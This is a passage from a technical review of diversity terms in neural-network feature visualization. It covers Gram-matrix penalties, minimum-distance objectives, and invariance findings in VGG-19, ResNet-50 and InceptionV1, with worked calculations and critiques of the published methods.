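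$$\frac{4 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 4}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{17}} = \frac{8}{17} \approx 0.47.$$

A shifted copy of the first image has the same Gram matrix as the original. The activations of 2 and 1 move to new positions, but the sums over positions don't change. The similarity is therefore 1, the maximum. This ignores the image's borders and is exact only for shifts by whole steps of the layer's grid. A fainter copy with every activation halved also has a similarity of 1, because halving the activations divides every entry of the matrix by four and cosine similarity ignores overall scale.

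Moving the curve and the fur to the same position does change the Gram matrix. With activations of 2 and 1 as before, the diagonal is still (4, 1), but both off-diagonal entries rise to 2. The similarity to the original image is $17/(5\sqrt{17})$, or about 0.82. The term thus rewards new textures and new combinations of features but not new positions, so images made with it can't show whether a unit tolerates a shift.

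We can also write the dot product of two Gram matrices in a form that makes this plainer. If $f$ holds the activations for one image and $g$ those for another, then

$$\operatorname{vec}(G^{(f)}) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G^{(g)}) = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} \Bigl(\sum_i f_i(p)\, g_i(q)\Bigr)^{2}.$$

In effect, the program compares every position $p$ in the first image with every position $q$ in the second and adds up the squared overlaps. Squares are never negative, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if no position in one image overlaps with any position in the other.

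### Layer, batch size and weight

Two free libraries, Lucid and Lucent, include the diversity term. Lucid is research code maintained by volunteers, and it runs on TensorFlow but doesn't support version 2. Lucent is a port of Lucid to PyTorch. The function for the term takes only a layer name, which has no default, and the user sets the weight by multiplying the result. The user also has to request a batch, because the term compares images with each other.

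A working recipe visualizes channel 9 of layer mixed5a, one of the channels shown in *Feature Visualization*. It optimizes four images of 128 by 128 pixels, compares them at the same layer, and gives the penalty a weight of 100. It runs for 512 steps, the default in Lucent, whereas the published pictures generally took 2,560.

The weight of 100 means little without the scale of the activations. In practice programs usually divide the double sum by the number of images, as does some PyTorch code that a user posted in the forum thread *How to penalize cosine similarity using torch.nn.CosineSimilarity?*. With an average similarity of $\bar{s}$ between pairs, the penalty before weighting is then

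$$\frac{B(B-1)\,\bar{s}}{B} = (B-1)\,\bar{s},$$

which for four images is at most 3. At a weight of 100 it can therefore lower the objective by no more than 300. One run of the recipe ended with an objective of about 745, so the average activation must have been between 745 and 1,045. The penalty was large enough to matter without outweighing the activation. In a network whose activations average around 1, the same weight would make the search gain far more from dissimilar images than from a strong response.

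The same formula explains why a weight that suits four images may not suit eight. With eight images, the penalty can reach 7 instead of 3, while the activation stays on the same scale because it is averaged over the batch. The number of images also limits how many facets can appear, since four images show at most four facets unless one image mixes several. The researcher chooses this number, as Nguyen and colleagues chose ten clusters, so it does not estimate how many facets there are.

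The sign of the term can also cause trouble. In the mixed5a recipe, the program maximizes the objective, the function returns the similarity as a positive number, and the user subtracts it. The code in the forum thread returns the negative of the similarity and calls it a loss, which is normally minimized. Minimizing that number on its own would make the images more alike.

There is less guidance on which layer to use for the comparison. Channels in early layers respond mostly to colors and simple textures, so comparing images there rewards differences in color and texture, while later channels respond to parts of objects. At the target's own layer, the images can never become completely dissimilar without giving up the response, because every image is supposed to activate the target channel strongly and so has a large entry for that channel in its Gram matrix. Comparing them one or more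 layers earlier allows two images to activate the target through different lower-level features. *Feature Visualization* doesn't compare these options, and says of the possible forms of the term that "we don't have much understanding of their benefits yet".

Whether the target is a channel or a single unit also matters. Lucent's *Native Objectives* documentation page explains that the channel objective averages the activation over all positions, which tends to fill the image with repeats of the same feature, while an objective for one position should give a single instance. But the Gram matrix still sums over the whole layer. If the image is larger than the unit's receptive field, the search can lower the similarity by changing parts of the image outside that field, which doesn't affect the unit's activation. Cropping the image to the receptive field, as Cadena and colleagues did, prevents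 this.

Finally, the total can be low even when two images are identical. Four images form six pairs. If two of the images are identical and the other pairs have a similarity of 0, the six similarities add up to 1. If every pair has a similarity of 0.2, they add up to 1.2. Minimizing the term therefore favors the batch with the duplicate, although most people would call the second batch more diverse. Cadena and colleagues avoided this by maximizing the smallest distance between any two images.

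### Curves, fur and balls

The examples in *Feature Visualization* come from GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier that later papers usually call InceptionV1. Its middle and later layers are named mixed3a through mixed5b. The targets that the article labels "units" are channels in this report's vocabulary.

Channel 97 of mixed4a is the simplest case. Ordinary activation maximization gives one curvy pattern, while adding the diversity term gives four that are all curvy but otherwise distinct. Any detail that appears in only one of the four is probably not essential for activating the channel. The result doesn't establish that the channel has exactly four facets.

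Channel 143 in the same layer shows how a single image can suggest the wrong explanation. Its ordinary optimized image contains two eyes and edges that curve only downward, which looks like the top of a dog's head. Some of the images from the diverse batch have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward, but all of them have a furry texture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the channel responds mostly to fur. They checked photographs that activate it, and these broadly supported the conclusion. One showed a spoon whose color and texture resembled a dog's coat.

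The photographs are important to that argument because the article doesn't report how strongly each image in the batch activated the channel. The diversity term lets the search accept a weaker response in exchange for a greater difference between images, so an image without eyes might be a poor stimulus that was produced only because it differed from the rest. The spoon is better evidence because it is a real photograph that activates the channel and wasn't optimized to differ from other images.

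In deeper layers, the images can differ in the kind of object they contain. The ordinary image for channel 9 of mixed5a suggests some sort of ball, and the diverse batch contains several types of ball with different surfaces. Photographs that activate the channel also show a range of balls. The batch for a channel in mixed4e varies more, containing cats, foxes and cars.

People who knew the method picked all four channels to illustrate it, so these examples don't show how often it works. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers layers mixed3a to mixed5b and gives a rough impression of where the method is useful. For mixed4d, it recommends using both the diverse images and the photographs to check what a channel responds to, because some channels in that layer respond to unrelated things. By mixed5b, the ordinary pictures are mostly "nonsensical collages", and identifying a subject usually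 requires both kinds of evidence.

### Why stray eyes appear

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raised two objections to their own method. The first is that pushing the images to differ can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes. A small calculation suggests why this happens.

In a layer with three channels, where the first is the target, two images that activate only the target, and equally strongly, might both have a Gram diagonal of (4, 0, 0). Their similarity is 1. If the search then adds a different unrelated feature to each image, away from the places where the target is active, the diagonals might become (4, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 4), and the similarity falls to 16/32, or 0.5. If the added features are stronger, with entries of 8 instead of 4, it falls to 16/80, or 0.2. The search has lowered the penalty by adding features unrelated to the target, without changing the target's activation.

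Adding eyes as decoration may be an especially easy way to make the images differ. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a channel in mixed4a that responds to dogs' eyes. If the program compares images at that layer, a small eye in one corner can activate a channel that is nearly inactive in the rest of the batch. I expect the same of other small, distinctive objects that have their own channel in the network.

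If an image in a diverse set lacks a feature and still activates the target strongly, the target doesn't need that feature. But the presence of a feature doesn't alone show that the target responds to it, because the diversity term may have added it. One can test this directly by painting over the feature and measuring the activation again. Removing an eye, for example, would lower the activation if the target responds to the eye, but not if the eye is only decoration.

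Measuring the activation of every finished picture is worthwhile even without a diversity term, because optimized images can activate a unit less than their appearance suggests. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer tested 90 inner units of the network ResNet50. Pictures made with the Fourier-based recipe from *Feature Visualization*, without a diversity term, activated the units less on average than the 50 most activating photographs did. This is surprising because the pictures were optimized for high activation, and a diversity penalty can only lower it further.

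The calculation also suggests why Goh and colleagues' gradient filter improved their diverse batches so much. With the filter, adding an eye to one image no longer makes it count as different from another, unless the target responds to eyes.

### Unnatural divisions, and what photographs do better

The second objection is that the images may differ in unnatural ways. For example, the ball channel's images don't separate soccer balls from golf and tennis balls. The formula doesn't refer to kinds of object, so changing the background color or the spacing of a pattern lowers the similarity as much as changing the sport does, if the effect on the Gram matrix is equal. In the example with curves and fur, both images contained both textures, and reversing the proportions reduced the similarity to less than half. Similarly, the images in a batch can all contain several kinds of ball, mixed in different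 proportions.

Clustering photographs tends to give more natural divisions, because a photograph rarely shows something that is half soccer ball and half tennis ball. In the movie theater example of Nguyen and colleagues, some pictures show the seats and others show the front of the building. A Gram-matrix term has no particular tendency to find this kind of division, and it ignores the difference in layout between the two facets.

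Görgün and colleagues developed the photograph-based approach further, and they too borrowed from style transfer. Their method records how the activations of each channel are distributed over positions in a set of reference photographs, usually 50. It then changes the synthetic image until its activations have similar distributions, rather than maximizing the activation. To compare the distributions, it sorts both sets of activations and matches them by rank. For an inner unit, it also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, which reduces incidental content such as the grass behind an animal. To separate the features of a polysemantic unit, they grouped 1,000 image patches with k-means before making the pictures.

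The results are much easier to recognize. For class units in ResNet50, a separate CLIP model ranked the intended class first for 67 percent of the pictures, compared with 7 percent for the Fourier-based recipe and 69 percent for real photographs. But a recognizable picture may not accurately show what the unit responds to. An image that matches the statistics of 50 photographs shows what those photographs have in common, and the method can display only the kinds of stimulus in the collection.

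That limit is the main argument for the diversity term, which can in principle produce a kind of image that no one has photographed. The term also works on any unit without a dataset search, and it is easy to try because it adds one line to an existing program. Both the diversity term and the dataset search give up some activation to gain variety. Bağcı and colleagues note that a longer list of the image regions that most activate a unit includes weaker activations and may cover more concepts. A researcher can see how far down such a list each region falls, whereas the activation lost to a diversity term depends on a weight whose effect is hard to predict.

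The two approaches fail in different ways, so each can be used to check the other. A facet that appears in both the optimized batch and the photographs is unlikely to be an artifact of the penalty, while one that appears only in the batch needs closer examination. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treated the dog-like channel this way.

### Diversity terms in other systems

Later work has used similar penalties for other purposes. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) generates images that a classifier will assign to a chosen class, for small datasets such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. One term in its objective penalizes cosine similarity between the images' features in the last fully connected layers. Another pushes a Gram matrix toward the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The stated aim is to make the features of different images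 orthogonal, so this Gram matrix presumably holds dot products between images, whereas the one in *Feature Visualization* holds dot products between channels. The identity matrix is a convenient target for how far apart the images should be, but there's no reason to think that real variants of a handwritten 7 have orthogonal features.

*TokenRepel* (2026) applies repulsion inside an image generator to stop it from returning near-copies when someone asks for several pictures. The generator represents each image as a grid of tokens, each with its own vector (a list of numbers). After an attention layer, where tokens exchange information, the method pushes a token's vector away from similar vectors in other images in the batch. It changes the vector's direction but keeps its length, on the grounds that direction captures meaning better.

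In *TokenRepel*, tokens repel each other only when they are too close, a feature that could be useful for visualizing units. The Gram-matrix term keeps rewarding further separation until the similarity reaches zero, even if the images are already plainly different, and at that stage adding decorations is an easy way to increase the separation. A penalty that switched off at moderate similarity might produce fewer decorations. But *TokenRepel* is designed to produce varied pictures in general and doesn't have to keep a unit's response high, so it provides no evidence about whether this would work for visualizing units.

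Researchers have also visualized the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature will represent one concept even where single units are polysemantic. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes such features in an image network by activation maximization from random noise. Its objective penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighboring pixels, but has no diversity term.

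Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, did the same for Stable Diffusion, a generator that turns noise into a picture over many steps, also without a diversity term. Any variety came from using five random seeds and up to three stages of generation at which a feature was most often active. One feature gave colorful diagonal strokes at every stage they examined, and another gave human figures at two of three stages. Single channels of the same layer gave less coherent pictures, such as a jumble of animals' eyes, noses and paws.

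Szokalski and Modrzejewski took the agreement across seeds and stages as a sign that the features are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single concept. The photographs and artworks that activate the features support this, but the agreement across seeds is weaker evidence than it seems. Searches restarted from random noise often end at the same peak even when the unit also responds to many other things. The starting images in this study were even more alike than random noise, because the generator produced them while the feature under study was artificially strengthened. Every search they tried without such a start collapsed into noise.

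Another of their features first looked like a muddy texture resembling a crowd of people. When they applied stronger random shifts, rotations and changes of size during the search, they got a clear picture of cables, which also appeared in the images that activate the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski acknowledge that individual features may still be multifaceted. Optimizing a batch of images with a diversity term would test this more severely than five seeds can, because any agreement between the images would have to persist despite a penalty on similarity.

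## Maximizing the smallest distance between images

Cadena and colleagues developed their diversity term at about the same time as the Gram-matrix term. They wanted to find units that behave like complex cells, which respond to shifted copies of one pattern. A Gram-matrix term would not have worked for this because it treats a pattern and a shifted copy of it as the same. It also adds up the similarity of all pairs, so it can leave two identical images in the batch.

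### The objective

Cadena and colleagues optimize a batch of images together, six in their published examples, starting from white noise. They maximize

$$L = \sum_{i} a(x_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term adds up the unit's activation over the batch. The second plays the same role as the regularization penalty in ordinary activation maximization. $P(x)$ is the probability that a separate model of natural images assigns to the image $x$, so the term rewards images that look like pieces of photographs. That model is PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The term's weight $\alpha$ was set to 0.0005 after looking at some trial results. The third term, which encourages diversity, is the distance between the two closest images in the batch, multiplied by $\lambda$.

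The distance comes from the feature space of the convolutional layer just before the unit's own. If $y(x)$ lists the activation of every channel at every position in that layer, then

$$d(x_i, x_j) = \lVert y(x_i) - y(x_j) \rVert,$$

the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers. This layer is a sensible place to compare the images because the unit computes its response from these activations. Two images can differ in their pixels in ways that the earlier layers have already discarded, and then the unit has nothing left to tolerate. If two images are far apart in the preceding layer and the unit responds strongly to both, the tolerance belongs to the unit.

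At any one step, the diversity term acts on only two images. Its gradient pushes the closest pair apart and leaves the other four alone, so those four change only in ways that raise their activation or make them look more natural. Once some other pair becomes the closest, the push moves to that pair. In a larger batch each image belongs to the closest pair less often, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits six images will push each of twenty images more weakly. (With the Gram-matrix term, adding images makes the penalty stronger.)

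Cadena and colleagues crop the images to the unit's receptive field and fix their overall contrast at half the average for ImageNet patches of the same size. If the contrast weren't fixed, the search could increase the distances just by raising it, since Euclidean distance grows with the activations.

### Choosing the weight

No single value of $\lambda$ works for every unit, because the scales of activations and distances vary between units. Cadena and colleagues therefore ran the optimization for each unit with $\lambda$ doubling from 0.02 to 20.48. They kept the largest value at which the batch's average activation stayed above a fixed share of the maximum, called the activation floor. For units in image classifiers, the floor was 90 percent of the activation obtained with $\lambda = 0$.

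They first tried this on the models of simple and complex cells, where they knew the right answer. For the pooled complex cell, whose response varies somewhat with phase, they set the floor at 80 percent because the response never falls below that level. With $\lambda = 0$, four of six images ended at the same phase. With $\lambda = 2$, the six images spread evenly over all phases. With $\lambda = 10$, the batch included images that drove the cell poorly. The simple cell behaved differently because it responds strongly at only one phase, so any separation between images lowers activation.

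This suggests scoring a unit's invariance by the smallest distance between any two images at the chosen $\lambda$. A unit that accepts only one rigid pattern should score near zero.

The choice of floor is less principled for a real unit than for the model cell. Nobody knows in advance how deep the ripples in a real unit's response are, and Cadena and colleagues chose 90 percent by looking at the images. Their rule also applies to the batch's average activation, not to each image. Five images at full activation and one at 40 percent would average 90 percent, so a set could include an image that activates the unit much less than the others.

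But a floor on the average also has an advantage. Suppose that a unit adds the outputs of four simple cells whose preferred phases are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For a patch of phase $\varphi$ its response is

$$|\cos\varphi| + |\sin\varphi|,$$

which varies between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$. At its worst phases the unit therefore gives 71 percent of its maximum. Six evenly spaced phases starting at 15 degrees give two images at 100 percent and four at about 87 percent. Their average is 91 percent, so the batch passes. If every image had to reach 90 percent, four of the six would fail, and the set would miss much of an invariance that most people would want to know about. Ding and colleagues, who later adapted the method to mouse neurons, required each image to reach 85 percent separately, and these four images would pass that test too. Whichever rule a researcher uses, the picture of a unit's invariance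 depends on it, so a set of images is hard to interpret without its floor.

### Smallest distance or average distance?

Cadena and colleagues justified rewarding the smallest distance, rather than the average over all pairs, with the energy model of a complex cell, which responds equally to all phases. They argued that the average Euclidean distance is largest when half the images are at one phase and half at the opposite phase, which leaves only two different pictures in the batch. They added that images evenly spaced in phase would have a smaller average distance whenever there are more than four of them.

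We can check this with six images. A Gabor patch of phase $\varphi$ is approximately a weighted sum of two fixed patches, with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, so the patches of all phases lie on a circle in pixel space, whose radius we set to 1. Two clusters of three images on opposite sides of the circle have nine pairs at distance 2 and six pairs at distance 0. Six evenly spaced images form a regular hexagon, with six pairs at distance 1, six at $\sqrt{3}$ and three at 2.

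| Measure over the 15 pairs | Two clusters of three | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Average squared distance | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Average difference in phase | 108° | 108° |
| Smallest distance | 0 | 1 |

On plain Euclidean distance, the measure that the argument names, even spacing wins clearly. The claim that clusters are optimal is therefore wrong for this example. On squared distance the two arrangements tie, and a short identity shows why. For $n$ points on a circle of radius 1,

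$$\sum_{i<j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = n^2 - \Bigl\lVert \sum_i x_i \Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The total squared distance is as large as possible whenever the points balance around the center, as they do in both the hexagon and the two clusters. Maximizing the average squared distance therefore favors neither coverage nor clusters.

Cadena and colleagues give the average distance between clustered images as 90 degrees, so they may have had differences in phase in mind. (The average is 90 if it includes each image's zero distance from itself, and 108 otherwise.) The claim still fails, because the two arrangements tie on this measure too. Tan (2016), in *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere*, gives short proofs of two theorems that cover arbitrarily many points. When we average the straight-line distance raised to some power, even spread is the only optimum for powers below 2, every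 balanced arrangement ties at exactly 2, and two opposite clumps score highest above 2. For distance measured along the circle, the change from even spread to clumps happens at a power of 1, where every arrangement that looks the same after a half-turn is equally good. So clumps would score highest if we averaged the squared difference in phase, for instance, but not on either measure that fits the text.

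Maximizing the minimum distance is still good advice, because most invariances are not perfect circles. If a unit tolerates rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction, for example, its images form something like a line segment. Six evenly spaced points on a segment of length 1 have an average pairwise distance of 0.47, while three points at each end have an average of 0.60. A researcher who maximized the average would therefore get two groups of near-identical pictures, which would look like two facets even though the unit accepts everything in between. The minimum distance is 0.2 for the even spacing and 0 for the clusters, so maximizing it favors the even spacing.

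Maximizing the average distance between images can work when their features form a circle but fail when that circle is mildly stretched. The feature space may exaggerate some phase differences and shrink others, turning the circle into something closer to an ellipse. Finch (2026), in *When Positivity Matters*, computed how to distribute points on an ellipse to maximize their average distance. When the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, the points still cover all of it, though only thinly along the flat sides. At three times as long, the middle of each flat side is empty. At five times, all the points sit on two arcs at the ends that make up about 23 percent of the curve.

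The minimum also has a weakness that matters for units with separate facets. Suppose a unit responds to exactly two rigid patterns that look nothing alike. Among six images, at least two must show the same pattern, so the smallest distance is zero however different the two patterns are. By this score, the unit would be no more invariant than a simple cell. The objective would also do little to guide the search toward the second pattern, because moving one image there doesn't raise the score while two others remain identical. The objective suits continuous invariances, which Cadena and colleagues were looking for, better than a handful of unrelated features.

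### Why a shifted pattern counts as different

In the earlier example of curves and fur, an image with activations of 2 and 1 had the same Gram matrix as its shifted copy. The Euclidean distance compares the layer position by position. If the activations of the two copies do not overlap, it is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2 .$$

The method therefore counts the shift as a large difference, and a batch can show that a unit tolerates it. But once the two copies no longer overlap, shifting them further apart does not increase the distance, so it does not measure how far the pattern moved.

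Sensitivity to position is useful only if the target is a single unit, since an image optimized for a whole channel tends to be a repeating texture regardless of what the unit responds to. In the network Cadena and colleagues studied, one unit responds to a circular pattern at the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing toward the bottom left. When they optimized an image so that every crop of it would activate the unit, which is close to optimizing the channel, they got a field of slanted edges without the circle.

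The channel objective thus hides the difference between two kinds of unit. One kind responds to a texture at any offset, so a single sheet of that texture easily activates it at every position. The other responds to a shape in one place, so its sheet is a compromise between competing positions. Both sheets look like textures, and only by measuring activations can we tell that the second unit responds weakly to most of its own sheet.

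### Invariance in the early layers of VGG-19

The main test was on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 that is mostly a plain stack of convolutional layers with small filters. Its layers are named by block and position within the block, so conv3_1 is the first layer of the third block and the fifth convolutional layer overall. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that the layers around conv3_1 best predicted the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. Many of those neurons are complex cells, so the team expected to find phase invariance in those layers.

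Cadena and colleagues examined layers from conv1_2 to conv3_4 and found a good deal of invariance. Even for the least invariant of the 256 units in conv3_1, the diversity term at least doubled the smallest distance between images compared with restarts from noise, while the average activation stayed above 90 percent of the maximum. They report increases of up to a hundredfold for the most invariant units. It isn't clear which units these were, since the axis of their histogram for conv3_1 is marked only up to 25.

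The largest ratios need careful interpretation. Each one divides the smallest distance with the diversity term by the smallest distance without it. If two restarts end at almost the same image, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is very large, as happened with the pooled complex cell. A hundredfold increase shows that restarts badly underestimated a unit's variety, but not that the unit is fifty times as tolerant as one whose distance only doubled.

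Any network of this design would have some tolerance, because a unit's total input is a weighted sum of many activations in the preceding layer, and many combinations of them give the same sum. To find out how much of the effect came from training, Cadena and colleagues repeated the procedure on a network with the same architecture and random weights. At every layer they studied, the diversity term raised the smallest distance much less in the random network than in the trained one before activation fell. They concluded that the network learns its invariance during training.

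I think the conclusion is probably right, but the comparison supports it slightly less than it appears to. Activations and distances have different scales in the two networks, so Cadena and colleagues divided both by their values at $\lambda = 0$. This makes the curves comparable, but the control then measures how much the diversity term adds to what restarts already find. If restarts in the random network end at widely scattered images, the gain will be small even for a tolerant unit. Comparing the smallest raw distances at $\lambda = 0$ in each network, suitably scaled, would help to rule this out. The images offer some independent support, because the trained units' image sets vary in ways that a person can describe, whereas Le and colleagues found in 2010 that the tolerances of random units were mostly disordered.

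### Texture detectors and shape detectors

In the trained network, the conv3_1 unit in channel 13 responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The grid lines can have any position and direction, and the background can be any color, but the grid spacing and the darkness of the lines have to be right. Cadena and colleagues call a unit like this a texture detector.

The unit in channel 22 responds to a circular outline that must be in the lower half of its receptive field but can vary in size and color. Across the six images, the light and dark bands that form the outline swap places or shift slightly, which changes the circle's color or size. The unit is a shape detector, which tolerates small, smooth distortions of a pattern, rather than a texture detector, which tolerates moving the whole pattern.

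To go beyond a few examples, they devised two indices. The shift-invariance index tests for texture detectors. They optimize a single image twice as wide and high as the receptive field, so that all receptive-field-sized crops of it activate the unit as strongly as possible on average. A soft circular window fades out each crop toward its edges. The index is

$$\frac{\text{average activation of all the crops}}{\text{average activation of the six diverse images}} .$$

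A perfect texture detector scores about 1, because any piece of the right texture is enough to activate it. A shape detector scores low, because it needs a shape in a particular position, such as a circle in the lower half, and no image can have that in every crop.

The second index, the linear-combination index, tests for shape detectors. Cadena and colleagues take each of the 15 possible pairs of the six images, average the two images pixel by pixel, restore the original contrast and measure how strongly the unit responds to the blend. The index is the average activation for the blends divided by the average activation for the six original images.

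We might expect a blend of two good images to be a bad one. For patterns that differ only in phase, however, it is usually another good one. Two Gabor patches of the same orientation and spacing, with phases $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, satisfy

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi_1) + \cos(\theta+\varphi_2) = 2\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{2}\Bigr)\cos\!\Bigl(\theta + \tfrac{\varphi_1+\varphi_2}{2}\Bigr),$$

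where $\theta$ stands for position across the stripes. The blend is a patch with the same stripes at the phase halfway between. It is fainter, but restoring the contrast corrects that. Only patches of exactly opposite phase cancel completely.

Cadena and colleagues extended this to a model unit that detects a top-left corner by adding two complex cells, one for the horizontal edge and one for the vertical edge. Each edge can shift a little without affecting the response, and blends of corners that activate the unit also activate it. If shape detectors in VGG-19 consist of such pieces, they should respond well to blends. A texture detector that responds to its texture at any rotation should respond poorly to them, because averaging two grids at different angles does not produce a grid.

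In VGG-19, the two indices were negatively correlated across units in a wide range of layers, most clearly in the third block. The definitions do not force this result, since a complex cell responds to both shifted patterns and blends and so would score high on both indices. The indices have the same denominator, so any error in it would push them up or down together, which would tend to hide a negative correlation. The evidence consists of scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relation is hard to judge. Cadena and colleagues treat texture and shape detectors as the two ends of a spectrum, with many units in between.

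They also found that shift invariance tends to fall in higher layers, even within the third block. The index measures only whether one uniform texture can strongly activate a unit at every offset. Units that respond to more complicated arrangements will fail that test even if they tolerate many other changes, so the result does not necessarily contradict the usual view that invariance builds up with depth.

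### ResNet-50 has almost no texture detectors

Cadena and colleagues then applied the same procedure to ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier from 2015 with about the same accuracy as VGG-19. It has skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. They chose early layers whose receptive fields were similar in size to those of the VGG-19 layers they had studied.

In ResNet-50, activation and diversity traded off much as they did in VGG-19, but the sets were less diverse on average at the 90 percent floor. Surprisingly, almost no units had an optimized texture whose crops looked like the unit's own diverse images, and the shift-invariance scores were much closer to zero than in VGG-19. Blends still activated the units strongly. ResNet-50 has many units in its early layers that tolerate local distortion, but almost none that respond to a texture regardless of its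 offset.

Ordinary activation maximization would not have revealed this difference, which shows the method's usefulness. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the difference could explain why style transfer works better with VGG networks than with residual ones. That is plausible, because style transfer relies on texture statistics that ignore position, but they did not test it. We also can't tell from one network of each kind whether the skip connections are responsible, since the two networks differ in depth and other respects. Testing this would require training matched networks with and without skip connections and computing both indices for each.

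The result also concerns individual units, but a layer can contain information that no single unit isolates. A network might represent a phase-invariant texture as a combination of several units, each of which also does something else. One unit in InceptionV1's second convolutional layer is a case of this kind. It fitted none of the families into which *Zoom In* and its companion articles sorted many of the network's early units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to split the unit's activity into simpler features. Some responded to brightness gradients or color contrast, and others behaved like complex cells. A search for diverse images on such a unit might show phase invariance mixed with unrelated changes, or miss it entirely.

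### Why the 2016 study saw no facets in early layers

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues reported no noticeable facets in the first two layers of their network and only slight ones in the third. Two years later, Cadena and colleagues found strong invariance in early layers of a different network, VGG-19. The layer names make the two studies confusing to compare, because the third layer in the 2016 study is the third convolution, while conv3_1 in VGG-19 is the fifth. When layers are compared by depth, the results overlap only partly and hardly conflict.

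The conflict is sharper when units are compared by how much of the image they cover. The 2016 network has large filters and large strides, so a unit in its second layer has a receptive field 51 pixels wide. In VGG-19, the receptive field is 24 pixels wide at conv3_1 and reaches 48 only at conv3_4. The units Nguyen and colleagues studied therefore cover at least as much of the image as those among which Cadena and colleagues found texture and shape detectors.

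The methods explain much of the remaining difference. Nguyen and colleagues started each search from the average of 15 image patches. If a unit responds to stripes at any phase, a cluster may well contain patches with different phases, and averaging them cancels the stripes and leaves a nearly gray image. The search then starts with no phase specified and moves toward the one that activates the unit most. The objective doesn't reward finding other phases, so several clusters can produce the same image even though the unit would respond to many others.

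The criteria also differed. Nguyen and colleagues looked by eye for different types of image, such as the inside and the outside of a movie theater. Six striped patches with shifted bars look like one facet by that standard, but the smallest-distance score counts them as far apart. The 2016 report is best read as claiming that early units do not have several kinds of preferred image. They could still have wide invariances.

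### Evidence from other networks

VGG-19 and ResNet-50 were standard networks at the time, but both are now more than ten years old, and nobody seems to have computed the two indices on newer networks. The best support comes from studies that used other methods.

In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a family of units in the second convolutional layer that they call complex Gabors. These units respond to an edge at a given orientation and are relatively insensitive to its exact position and to which side is dark. The evidence includes pictures and the weights, which show that each unit combines several first-layer Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs that detect the same pattern with light and dark reversed. This is essentially Hubel and Wiesel's proposal for complex cells, and the same arrangement as the four pooled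 simple cells described earlier. Because the finding rests partly on the weights, it doesn't depend on any choice of distance or activation floor. It confirms that early phase invariance also occurs outside VGG-19, though Olah and colleagues did not measure how common it is.

*SEIS* (2026) scores whole ResNet layers for invariance and for equivariance, which means that a layer's activations change in a regular way when the image changes. In ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, invariance rose with depth and equivariance fell. We would expect this higher equivariance in early layers if few of their units ignore shifts. But the layer scores do not show whether individual units are phase-invariant. The networks were also trained on much smaller images than the networks Cadena and colleagues studied, and *SEIS* does not compare them with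 VGG-19.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) directly supports the more general claim that searching for variety on purpose finds more than restarts do. For each of 77 output units, its method produced ten images that kept the activation high while changing the network's internal representation as much as possible. These images differed from one another more than the results of ten separate searches for a single best image did, and more than random pairs of natural photographs did. The method doesn't use gradients and is quite unlike the 2018 algorithm of Cadena and colleagues, so the advantage over restarts doesn't depend on their particular objective.

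## Searching outward from one strongly activating image

Optimizing a batch for diversity pushes its images away from one another. A researcher can instead take one strongly activating image as a reference and look for images that differ from it as much as possible but still activate the unit. Their distance from the reference indicates how much the image can change before it stops activating the unit.

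Searching outward from one image is almost as old an idea as activation maximization. In a March 2010 talk, *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, Erhan presented new tools for visualizing the invariance manifold of units in a network's upper layers. A unit's invariance manifold is the connected set of images over which its response stays near its maximum. A year earlier, Erhan and colleagues had found that most random starting points led to the same pattern. If a unit has only one peak, any variety in the images that strongly activate it must lie around that peak.

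In *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tsai and Cox (2016) searched at fixed distances from a unit's best image. They gave all images the same overall magnitude, so the images lie on a sphere and the distance between two of them is an angle. After finding the best image, they searched for the most activating image at exactly 18 degrees from it, then at 36, 54, 72 and 90 degrees, starting each search from the previous result. They called this series the invariance path. They described the fixed distances as a main difference from Erhan and colleagues' 2010 method, because fixing the distance forces the search to explore.

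A unit that only computes a weighted sum of the pixels gives a natural zero point. If $w$ holds its weights, an image at angle $\delta$ from the best one has the response

$$w \cdot x = E\,\lVert w \rVert \cos\delta,$$

whatever direction the search took. The response of such a unit falls along the cosine curve in every direction, so it has no invariance to find. For the energy model of a complex cell, by contrast, shifting the phase by $\delta$ moves the image by exactly the angle $\delta$, and the response stays at its maximum all the way to 90 degrees. Tsai and Cox scored invariance by the area between a unit's curve and the cosine.

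Tsai and Cox applied this to 6,400 units from small, randomly generated networks with one or two convolutional layers. The invariance paths mostly showed changes of phase in the one-layer networks and more complicated changes of shape in the two-layer networks. The two groups had nearly the same invariance scores, but they differed much more when Tsai and Cox searched for the direction in which the response fell fastest. In that direction, the response fell faster than the cosine in the two-layer networks but not in the one-layer networks.

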